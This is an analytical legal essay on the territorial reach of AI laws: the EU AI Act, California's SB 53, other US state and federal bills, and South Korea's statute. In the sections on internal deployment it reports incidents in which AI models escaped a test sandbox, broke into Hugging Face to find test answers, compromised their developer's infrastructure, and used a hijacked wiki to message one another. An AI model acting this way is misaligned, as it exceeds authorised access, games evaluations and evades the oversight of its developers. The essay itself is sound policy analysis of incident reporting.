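*Wood Pulp* (1988) concerned about forty producers from outside the Community, including Finnish, Canadian and American firms. The Commission had found that they coordinated their prices for European customers. The Court of Justice distinguished between forming such an agreement and implementing it, and held that jurisdiction depends on where it is implemented, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by making their agreements abroad. The producers had implemented theirs by selling in the Community at coordinated prices, and it did not matter whether they used local subsidiaries or agents. The Court described this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction. Its adviser, Advocate General Darmon, had recommended an effects test,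 but the Court avoided taking a position on one.

*Gencor* (1999) concerned a merger of platinum businesses whose mines were in South Africa. The South African authority had no objection, but the Commission prohibited the merger because two suppliers would have dominated the market. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that international law allows such a prohibition when a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. It then considered whether the prohibition interfered improperly with South Africa, and found no conflict because South Africa had permitted the merger but had not required it. Justice Souter had reasoned the same way in *Hartford Fire*.

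The Court of Justice approved this "qualified effects" test in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep computer makers from buying a rival's chips. Intel objected that some of the arrangements were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and concerned chips for delivery in China. The Court held that the Commission could rely on effects as well as implementation, and that probable effects were enough. It also held that the Commission could consider Intel's strategy as a whole, since otherwise a company could escape by dividing its conduct into small parts. The Court sent the case back on another ground.

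Data protection law uses a different test. Article 3(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company with no establishment in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there. Under recital 23, the question for offers is whether there are signs that the company "envisages" serving people in the Union. A website that Europeans can open isn't enough, but prices in a European currency or references to European customers may be. The Ohio agency would therefore have a good defence under this part of the GDPR, but may not have one under the AI Act.

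| Rule | Link to the Union | Must the effect be substantial? | Role of intention or foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wood Pulp* | The company implements its agreement there | No | None |
| *Gencor* and *Intel* | The company's conduct has effects there | Yes, and immediate | The effect must be foreseeable |
| GDPR Article 3(2) | The company offers goods or services to people there, or monitors them | No | For offers, the company must envisage serving people there |
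| AI Act, market trigger | The company supplies a system or model there | No | A model's developer can exclude the Union |
| AI Act, output trigger | Somebody uses a system's output there | No | Article 2 requires none, but Recital 22 refers to intention |

The market trigger is close to the test in *Wood Pulp*, because the company does part of the regulated act in the Union by supplying its product there. It may also involve targeting, since the Commission reads "placing on the market" in line with its general guide to EU product rules, under which an online offer counts if the seller directs it at users in the Union.

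The output trigger is closer to an effects test, because it can apply when a company has done all its work abroad and only a consequence of that work reaches the Union. But it requires only that the output be used in the Union, not that it cause harm there, and it has no size threshold, so a single credit score is enough. The Commission would therefore face a lower standard in applying the AI Act to the contractor in Bangalore than it did in blocking a merger in the world platinum market.

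The Act also contains no balancing clause like section 403. It accommodates foreign governments only by exempting their public authorities, along with international organisations, when they use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the Union or its member states, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights. According to recital 22, this exemption respects existing arrangements with foreign partners. The legislature thus weighed foreign interests in advance, but it gave no comparable exemption to private companies whose own governments already regulate them.

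The Court of Justice could still limit the output trigger by requiring a genuine connection with the Union before the Act applies, because it reads EU legislation consistently with international law where it can. That would probably help the recruitment firm in Toronto, whose only link to the Union is an email that someone else sent. The contractor in Bangalore has a strong connection, since it works for a European bank on European customers' data.

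### Territorial or extraterritorial

Scholars disagree about whether to call such rules "extraterritorial". In 2014, Joanne Scott, a professor of EU law, proposed reserving the word for laws that bind people with no relevant link to the regulating state's territory. She uses "territorial extension" for laws that depend on such a link but take account of conduct abroad, and finds that the EU often uses this approach. The market trigger fits that description. Bartylla likewise sees the market trigger as a traditional product safety rule, and treats only the output trigger as new. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) instead attributes an intended "extraterritorial effect" to the Act as a whole, and gives as an example the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union.

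Much of this disagreement is about what "extraterritorial" means. A rule about supplying models in France is territorial if we look at what triggers the law, but extraterritorial if we look at where people must change what they do, because the engineers who test and secure the model are in California. The trigger matters more to whether the rule is legal, since a state needs a link to the conduct it regulates. The location of the people who must change what they do better explains why foreign governments object.

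EU aviation policy shows that a rule's legal reach may not determine whether the EU keeps applying it to foreign companies. The EU required airlines to hold emission permits for entire flights to and from its airports, including the parts over the ocean or other countries. In 2011 the Court of Justice upheld the scheme because each flight began or ended in the Union. The United States, China and other countries continued to object, and within a year of the ruling the Commission proposed to suspend the scheme for intercontinental flights.

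Yew and colleagues expect some companies to comply with the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, for example by distancing their systems and models from the Union market. A rule that depends on use or effects is harder to avoid this way, which is an argument for an output trigger despite its vagueness. But the trigger does not cover models, so it does little to stop companies from avoiding the frontier duties.

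### Copyright and training abroad

One duty on model providers concerns acts that may have ended before the model reached Europe. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs under the 2019 copyright directive. The directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving its rights. For online material, rightsholders can reserve their rights in a machine-readable form.

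Suppose a newspaper in Paris posts such a reservation, and a Californian developer copies its articles onto servers in Oregon to train a model. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that copyright is territorial, so an act is governed mainly by the law of the place where it occurs. American law therefore determines whether the copying in Oregon infringed copyright. The same principle affected the photo agency Getty Images in London, which dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

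Under recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a model on the Union market should meet the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. Quintais asks whether a developer can release a model in the Union if its training complied with the law of the country where it took place but not with European rules. Meta and Google, which both train such models, supported the research project, though Quintais describes the work as academically independent.

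The argument for applying the duty is that it regulates entry to the European market, not copying in Oregon. A foreign developer must have a copyright policy to sell a model in Europe, just as a foreign manufacturer must follow European rules to sell toys there. Without the duty, developers could train models where copyright is weakest and then undercut European competitors, an advantage recital 106 aims to prevent. The duty also belongs to public law. Quintais contrasts the Act, under which an authority supervises compliance in the public interest, with copyright, which gives private owners rights they can enforce themselves. The duty would not give the newspaper a claim for infringement in Oregon, and would only allow the Commission to act against the provider for lacking an adequate policy.

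The opposing argument is that Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in the United States. On this reading, a developer that does all its copying there has nothing to comply with at the training stage, and a recital cannot extend the duty. The comparison with toys is also imperfect, because toy rules mainly concern whether the toy is safe for the child, while this duty concerns how the developer obtained its training material. Two models might behave identically in Europe even if only one developer had respected rightsholders' reservations.

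This is in some tension with the Commission's brief in *Abitron*, which relied on the territorial division in trademark treaties, because copyright treaties rest on a similar division. In *Abitron*, an American jury had awarded damages for sales in Europe, whereas the AI Act only sets a condition for selling in the Union. But the difference may be small for a developer that trains one model for the whole world. It can't easily remove the newspaper's articles from the European version of a finished model, so it must either respect the reservation in Oregon from the start or train a second model.

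Scholars disagree about whether the directive's exception covers generative AI. Quintais reports that some treat all the copying involved in training as text and data mining, while others exclude some or all of it. If the exception does not apply, copying in the Union would generally need permission even where the rightsholder had posted no reservation, and European and American rules on training would differ more.

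Recital 106 leaves little doubt that the legislature wanted to cover foreign training, and a court could reach that result by reading Article 53 as a condition of supply. The textual objection is still serious, because the legislature could have required providers to respect reservations wherever they train but instead referred to a body of law that applies only within the Union.

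## Models a foreign developer never releases

A Californian developer can train a model, use it internally and never offer it to a customer. The AI Act's market trigger is then not met, although the model could still harm people in the Union. It might break into a hospital's computers in Lyon, or thieves might copy its weights and use them there. Such a model may well be the strongest a company has. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

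Lawyers and researchers use the term "internal deployment" for a developer's use of an unreleased model inside its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the difficulty of regulating this use to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger starts when the product reaches outside customers. Neither assumption fits a model used inside the company, often with fewer safeguards than the public version and with access to the company's own code.

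### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and intended to keep the models off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the models' actions.

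Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model about as large as OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which says the research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the model and had since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating one step of the intrusion and copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

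Hugging Face is an American platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI says the affected Hugging Face servers were in four regions, which it does not name, so it is unclear whether any of those servers, or the people whose data they held, were in the Union. The models also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports. Whether the AI Act required this depends on whether the Act covers a model like this one.

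### Four ways to read Article 2(1)

The Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, finds four readings of Article 2(1) that would still cover it.

The best of them relies on the definition of putting into service, which expressly includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Suppose the Californian developer gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding system it built for itself. It has arguably supplied the system to itself for use in the Union. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, as other EU product laws do.

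It is harder to argue that the developer has placed the system on the market, because a company that hands a tool to its own staff has not put it on a market in any ordinary sense. Placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but Pistillo points out that this need not mean a sale. The Commission's guide to EU product rules refers to providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU regulation on deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading, because it would give "placing on the market" almost the same meaning as "putting into service", and the legislature used both terms.

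The developer might also count as a deployer located in the Union, because its Dublin office uses the system. Pistillo suggests that individual employees could qualify too. That seems doubtful, because an engineer at work uses the system under the employer's authority.

Finally, the output trigger might apply if the developer runs an AI research system only in California and sends the results to its staff in Dublin, who use them there. Neither the trigger nor the Act's description of outputs distinguishes between systems a company sells and systems it keeps.

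| Reading | Link to the Union | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting into service | The developer uses its own system there | Systems |
| Placing on the market | The developer makes a system or model available for business use on the Union market | Systems and models |
| Deployer in the Union | The office or staff using the system are there | Systems |
| Output used in the Union | Somebody there uses the results | Systems |

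The last column shows a problem for frontier AI. The frontier duties apply to models, but only the weakest of the four readings covers models directly. The other three would make the developer answerable for its coding system but not for the model inside it.

### Recital 97

Pistillo closes this gap with Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers usually use a model through a coding tool, or as an agent with access to files and computing power, and a developer usually builds such a system before releasing anything. Giving the Dublin engineers the coding system would therefore count as placing the model on the market too.

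Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a company's narrow internal tools and leave out its most capable models.

The recital then makes an exception, saying that the duties for models should not apply to a model that the developer uses for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. An engineer's coding assistant could easily fall within this exclusion. Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote, although it looks like the most serious objection to the argument.

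But the sentence after the exclusion provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A court could take this to mean that the exclusion for internal processes is not available for these models, or only that they get no lighter treatment once they are on the market. The first interpretation better suits the purpose of the frontier duties and gives effect to the word "always". Still, a recital cannot override Article 2(1), which covers a model only once its provider places it on the market.

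The Commission has taken a position between the two extremes. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list internal use as a way to place a model on the market, but only where the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports. The recital excludes some internal use, and the Commission in effect treats all other internal use as market entry. Pistillo shortens the Commission's example to a model "used for internal processes", which makes its position sound broader than it is.

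Under the Commission's approach, an unreleased model that checks every message sent to a public chatbot would probably count, because the chatbot could not run safely without it. A model that sorts the company's invoices would not count. The answer is less clear for a model that helps design the company's next model. The next model may depend on that work, but the research process is not obviously "essential for providing" the product in the sense the Commission meant.

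### A model used only in the United States

If the developer closes the Dublin engineers' accounts and lets only staff in San Francisco use the system, it no longer uses the system in the Union, has no deployer there and sends no results there. None of the four readings would then apply the Act to the model, however capable or dangerous it is. A company could therefore keep its strongest model out of the Act by restricting a few logins, which would cost much less than giving up European customers.

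Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the memorandum, sets out a "clear-cut rule" that using a system or its outputs in the EU triggers the Act, whether the system is internal or external. The rule depends on the words "in the EU", and Pistillo concedes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union" or "on the Union market" in the Act's definitions.

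The Commission's example allows one way to cover a model that never leaves San Francisco. If French customers subscribe to a chatbot that depends on the unreleased model, the developer arguably uses that model to provide a service in the Union, wherever the model runs. This argument could cover much of what large developers do internally, because most of them sell something in Europe, but it would not cover a developer with no European customers.

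Harm in the Union does not make the Act apply under any of these readings. If a model escaped from a test in San Francisco and damaged the hospital in Lyon, someone might argue that its output had been used there, although nobody at the hospital would have used it and the developer would not have intended it to reach France. Even if a court accepted the argument, the Act would cover only the AI system, not the model.

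Fixed triggers are also less convenient when a model is never released. The AI Office can check a website to find out whether a model is on sale in France, but it can't see who has access to an internal system in Dublin. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release produces signals such as user reports, press coverage and outside research, while internal use produces none, so a regulator learns about it mainly from the company. The AI Office may therefore need information from a company to determine whether the company has a duty to provide it.

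### Research and testing

Even with a link to the Union, the developer has three provisions to rely on.

Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a developer never places its model on the market, everything it does with the model literally happens "before" that point, so a model it uses for research would never count as a general-purpose model in law. The more sensible interpretation is that the exclusion covers a stage of development that ends when the company starts to rely on the model for its daily work. Recital 97 supports this by limiting the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The exclusion would therefore not cover a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department, though it might indefinitely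 cover one that does nothing except AI research.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity "prior to" a system or model being placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this phrase only sets when the Act begins to apply, which is when the company deploys the system, internally or externally. Recital 25 supports this argument because it preserves the duty to comply once research leads to a system that the company puts into service. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers everything from early experiments through training to final adjustments, or only some of these steps.

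Article 2(8)'s exemption for development and testing is a considerable obstacle in the Hugging Face case. Pistillo's readings apply only to a system in use, but OpenAI's accounts describe the unreleased model in training and evaluation, which are plainly development and testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep this test inside it.

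The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the duties for general-purpose models, asks signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. If a model later comes under the Act, these commitments can cover the earlier work on it. If the developer never releases the model, the Act may never apply, and that work may not be covered. The odd result is that a company could owe the EU more care in testing a model it plans to sell than in testing a stronger one it plans to keep in-house.

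Article 2(6) differs in that it can exempt a system even after the company has put it into service. It covers systems and models that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else. Whether frontier developers can rely on it depends largely on whether AI research counts as scientific. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term.

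Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, scientific research in AI would include training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw. Work on making training more efficient would be product-oriented, even if scientists did it.

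The comparison is useful but has limits, several of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scale alone is hard to apply, because some science is enormous, such as particle physics at CERN, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. A tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing. Purpose alone is no easier to apply, because a company may use a general discovery about learning in its next product. On either criterion, though, a company could not easily exempt its largest models merely by calling them research models. OpenAI's unreleased model was comparable in scale to one of its commercial products, and a court would want to know what the research was for.

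### Whether OpenAI had to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Commentators disagree about whether this duty applied to the events of July.

Küsters, an analyst at the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act probably did not cover the incident. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) exempted the testing, and the reporting duty applies to models already on the market. Küsters regards this as a structural fault, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Air accident investigators, by contrast, investigate accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

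Andrš is more open to coverage and warns that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Andrš considers the question especially important because AI systems may come to build their own successors, and this would often happen entirely inside a company.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible basis for that distinction is GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the Union market, it was the provider of a covered model, and the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applied to its tests of that model, because it covers only testing before market entry. The duty to report could then rest on the released model's smaller part in the intrusion, provided that the incident was serious enough. If OpenAI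 had tested only the unreleased model, that basis would have been missing, though the harm to Hugging Face might have been much the same.

Küsters seems right about the unreleased model alone, at least while OpenAI was only training and testing it. Bastians and Herbosch may still be right about the incident as a whole. If so, the duty depended on which models were in the test, which has little to do with how dangerous the test was.

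OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not show which view is correct. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, so a cautious company has good reason to file one even if it doubts that the law requires it. OpenAI also filed a separate report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing and said that such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. He would not say when OpenAI had sent it, although the events dated from the spring and the Act requires prompt reporting. His remarks do not settle when the Act applies to an unreleased model.

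### California's duty on internal use

California avoids much of this argument because its statute, SB 53, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models. The duty applies even if a developer has sold nothing. The Californian company that restricts its model to staff in San Francisco would escape the EU Act under all four readings, but it would still have to comply with SB 53.

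METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, explains that the developer must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper report that these summaries are quarterly and confidential. They find the duty weaker than it looks, because the state receives the company's summary of a risk without the data behind it and cannot check it independently. The statute also leaves some important terms undefined, such as what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

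SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrower than its risk-assessment rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, and the Hugging Face incident caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

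Arnold and Llerena think the incident may have met some of these conditions but probably not all. The models broke out of their test, but they may have been using every available means to solve it without trying to hide anything. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company, so the condition about the evaluation's purpose is arguably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to establish. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

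A law can cover internal use and still not require a report when internal testing goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event reveals, for example about unexpected capabilities or failed security, even if it causes no serious harm. GovAI similarly recommends that reporting rules include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under either change, the duty to report would no longer depend on whether a released model was involved. A foreign regulator would still need a link to the developer, since an American company's near miss in an American laboratory may have no effect in Europe.

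## How American and Asian AI laws reach foreign developers

California's SB 53 applies even to a developer that has sold nothing, but it has no clause specifying what connection the developer must have to California. New York and Illinois borrowed most of the statute and added such a clause for their own states. South Korea's law instead applies based on effects within the country, and China's based on services offered to the public there. These laws would therefore apply somewhat differently to a Paris company that trains a frontier model.

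### Three American states

All three state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical". Neither threshold is tied to a place, so the Paris company could exceed both without any revenue from the United States.

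California's legislature included a territorial link in an older law, which requires developers to document their training data if a system is "made publicly available to Californians for use", according to the official digest of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 has no similar condition. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* tells clients that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. This is sensible advice, but for California it adds a condition that the legislature left out.

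A Californian court would probably also read a territorial limit into SB 53. California has its own presumption against extraterritoriality, and in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) the state's supreme court relied on it to hold that a Californian statute did not cover claims about overtime worked in other states. The Paris company would have a good argument that SB 53 does not cover training in France for French customers. Its argument would be much weaker if it sold the model in Los Angeles, because several of the statute's duties arise when a developer releases a model.

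New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

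If the Paris company sells access to one bank in Manhattan, it has deployed the model partly in New York. The reach of "developed" and "operating" is less predictable. A model might be "developed" partly in New York because a small team in Brooklyn prepared some of the training data, even if nobody in the state can use the result. "Operating" could refer to where the servers run or where the model acts. The clause also applies to the model rather than the developer's own conduct. If thieves stole the Paris company's weights and ran them on a server in Buffalo, the model would be operating in New York on a literal reading, even if the company had never dealt with anyone there. A court might well reject that reading.

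Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Its main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins says the law applies to a developer that "develops, deploys, or operates a frontier model in whole or in part within Illinois". If courts read it that way, the law would not cover a company merely because someone stole its model weights and used them in Chicago.

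Foreign companies often build on American models that anyone can download, and the Illinois drafts covered this too. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version a chamber passed before enactment, counts the computing for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. A company in Seoul that spends very little on adapting a large American model could therefore end up with a frontier model. An Illinois Senate amendment made the company that modifies a model, not the original developer, responsible for the modified version if it meets the definition of a frontier developer for that version. For a company that spends little on the modification, that depends on whether the original developer's computing counts. In practice, the revenue threshold would spare most such companies the heavier duties.

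### What the Constitution lets a state do

An American state that regulates companies elsewhere also faces a limit that does not bind Congress, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and the Supreme Court infers from this that states may not discriminate against outside commerce or burden it too heavily. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help the Act survive a challenge under this doctrine. Such a challenge is a realistic prospect because the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on commerce grounds.

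The general test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Court held that a law which treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where they came from. The grower already had a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to build a second one for about $200,000. Arizona lost because better publicity for its melons did not justify that cost.

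Until *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), companies could also argue for a much stricter rule, under which a state law was almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. The case concerned California's ban on the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat a good deal of pork but raise few pigs, so farmers in places like Iowa and North Carolina bore nearly all the cost of new barns. The justices unanimously rejected the stricter rule. They read the older cases as being about states that favoured their own businesses, and pointed out that a great many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere.

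California's pork law is the same kind of rule as a frontier AI law that sets conditions for selling a model. It governed sales in California but also changed barns in Iowa. SB 53 may likewise change how engineers work in Texas or Paris by governing releases in California. After *Ross*, the change in Paris is not enough to strike down the law.

The producers also lost their claim under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Four of the five saw no substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Barrett thought the burden was substantial but that a court could not weigh it against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas agreed with her that judges cannot weigh such different things. The other six justices thought that courts sometimes can. The balancing test in Section 403 had the same problem, which evidently arises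 even when both interests belong to parts of one country.

Frontier AI laws look fairly safe under *Pike*. States claim that these laws protect against mass casualties, a benefit a court would find hard to dismiss as slight. The burden is mostly the cost of assessing risks and writing documents, and a developer can do much of this work once because the three states use nearly the same definitions. If later states demanded incompatible tests, the burden would grow and a developer would have a stronger case.

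A bigger weakness is that SB 53 does not require a link to California. In *Ross*, the Court left in place an older objection to laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. Its example was *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois statute that let the state block a company takeover even if none of the company's shareholders lived in Illinois. The Paris company could raise the same objection if California tried to apply SB 53 to it before it had done anything in California. A court can avoid the problem by interpreting the statute to require a link to California.

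The Paris company could also argue that only the federal government should deal with foreign companies, but a court would probably leave that objection to Congress. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down local taxes on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the country needs to speak with one voice in foreign trade. Yet in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinational groups despite strong protests from Britain and other governments, and left it to Congress to intervene if the protests became a problem. Congress had known of the dispute for years and had done nothing.

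### The bills in Congress

A federal statute would avoid this constitutional problem, but it would have to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. A foreign developer might therefore have to follow both federal and state rules.

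The most detailed wording is in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition does not mention companies based abroad, but it is broad enough to include some. In American law, "foreign commerce" means trade between the United States and other countries. The Paris company would take part in it by selling to Americans, and arguably by renting servers in Virginia, but a developer that bought, built and sold only within Europe would not.

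References to foreign commerce do not normally rebut the presumption. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American company sued over discrimination. The statute defined commerce to include trade between a state and any place outside it, but the Supreme Court found this definition too general to extend the statute to a workplace abroad. *Abitron* treated the trademark statute's definition of commerce similarly. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's co-sponsor, refers to "any entity" in such commerce, but the Court has held that the word "any" does not rebut the presumption either.

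Congress responded to the Saudi case within months by amending the discrimination statute to cover American citizens who work abroad for American-controlled employers. The amendment excused employers where compliance would break the law of the country where the work takes place. Congress could do the same for AI with a clause of a few lines that names developers based abroad, states what link they need with the United States, and deals with true conflicts with foreign law.

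Without such a clause, a court would have to identify the focus of each duty. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others "in interstate or foreign commerce", so the Paris company deploys its model in America when it sells subscriptions in Ohio. But the bill also requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework that applies to "each frontier model of such developer". Read literally, this duty would cover even models that the company offers only in Europe or uses only in its own offices, because it sells another model in Ohio. Under the presumption, the company could reasonably argue that the duty should cover only the models it offers to Americans.

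An oddity in the size thresholds favours foreign developers. A company is a large developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million over the previous 36 months and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending counts only if the company paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". A French company's salaries for French engineers in Paris arguably don't qualify, so it could spend $2 billion on development and remain below the threshold. The drafters probably added the phrase to show that Congress had power to legislate, without considering which companies it would exclude.

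The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, counts harm anywhere in the world, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. It excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" but has no matching exclusion for other governments. A Paris developer that built a model for the French defence ministry would therefore get less protection than an American company doing the same work for the Pentagon.

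These details may change. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but no new text had appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The same article describes another bill, which covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. Using American prices helps the bill reach foreign developers, because a company could not stay below the threshold just by having cheap electricity at home.

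Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A licence requirement for releases in the United States would avoid the presumption against extraterritoriality, as would a ban on offering untested models to American customers. If the Act requires a licence for "release" without mentioning a place, courts would probably confine the requirement to American releases.

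The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention foreign developers. The omission matters most for the emergency power. Officials would especially want to use that power if a model on a server in France were attacking American networks, but general wording might not cover that case because the developer's conduct and the model's operation would both be in France.

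### South Korea's effects clause

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The American bills leave the question of foreign reach to judges. The Korean effects test is very short. Unlike Judge Hand's test, it does not require intent, and it has none of the qualifiers in the American competition statute of 1982.

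The text of Korea's AI Basic Act includes neither an effects test nor a balancing of interests, but Korean judges may add the test and a limited form of balancing, as they have in competition law. Korea's competition law has a similar clause on conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. In a 2014 case about foreign airlines that had fixed surcharges on air cargo, the Supreme Court of Korea limited that clause to direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. It also held that Korean law should give way to a conflicting foreign law if the need to respect the foreign law is clearly greater, a rule close to subsection (3) of section 403.

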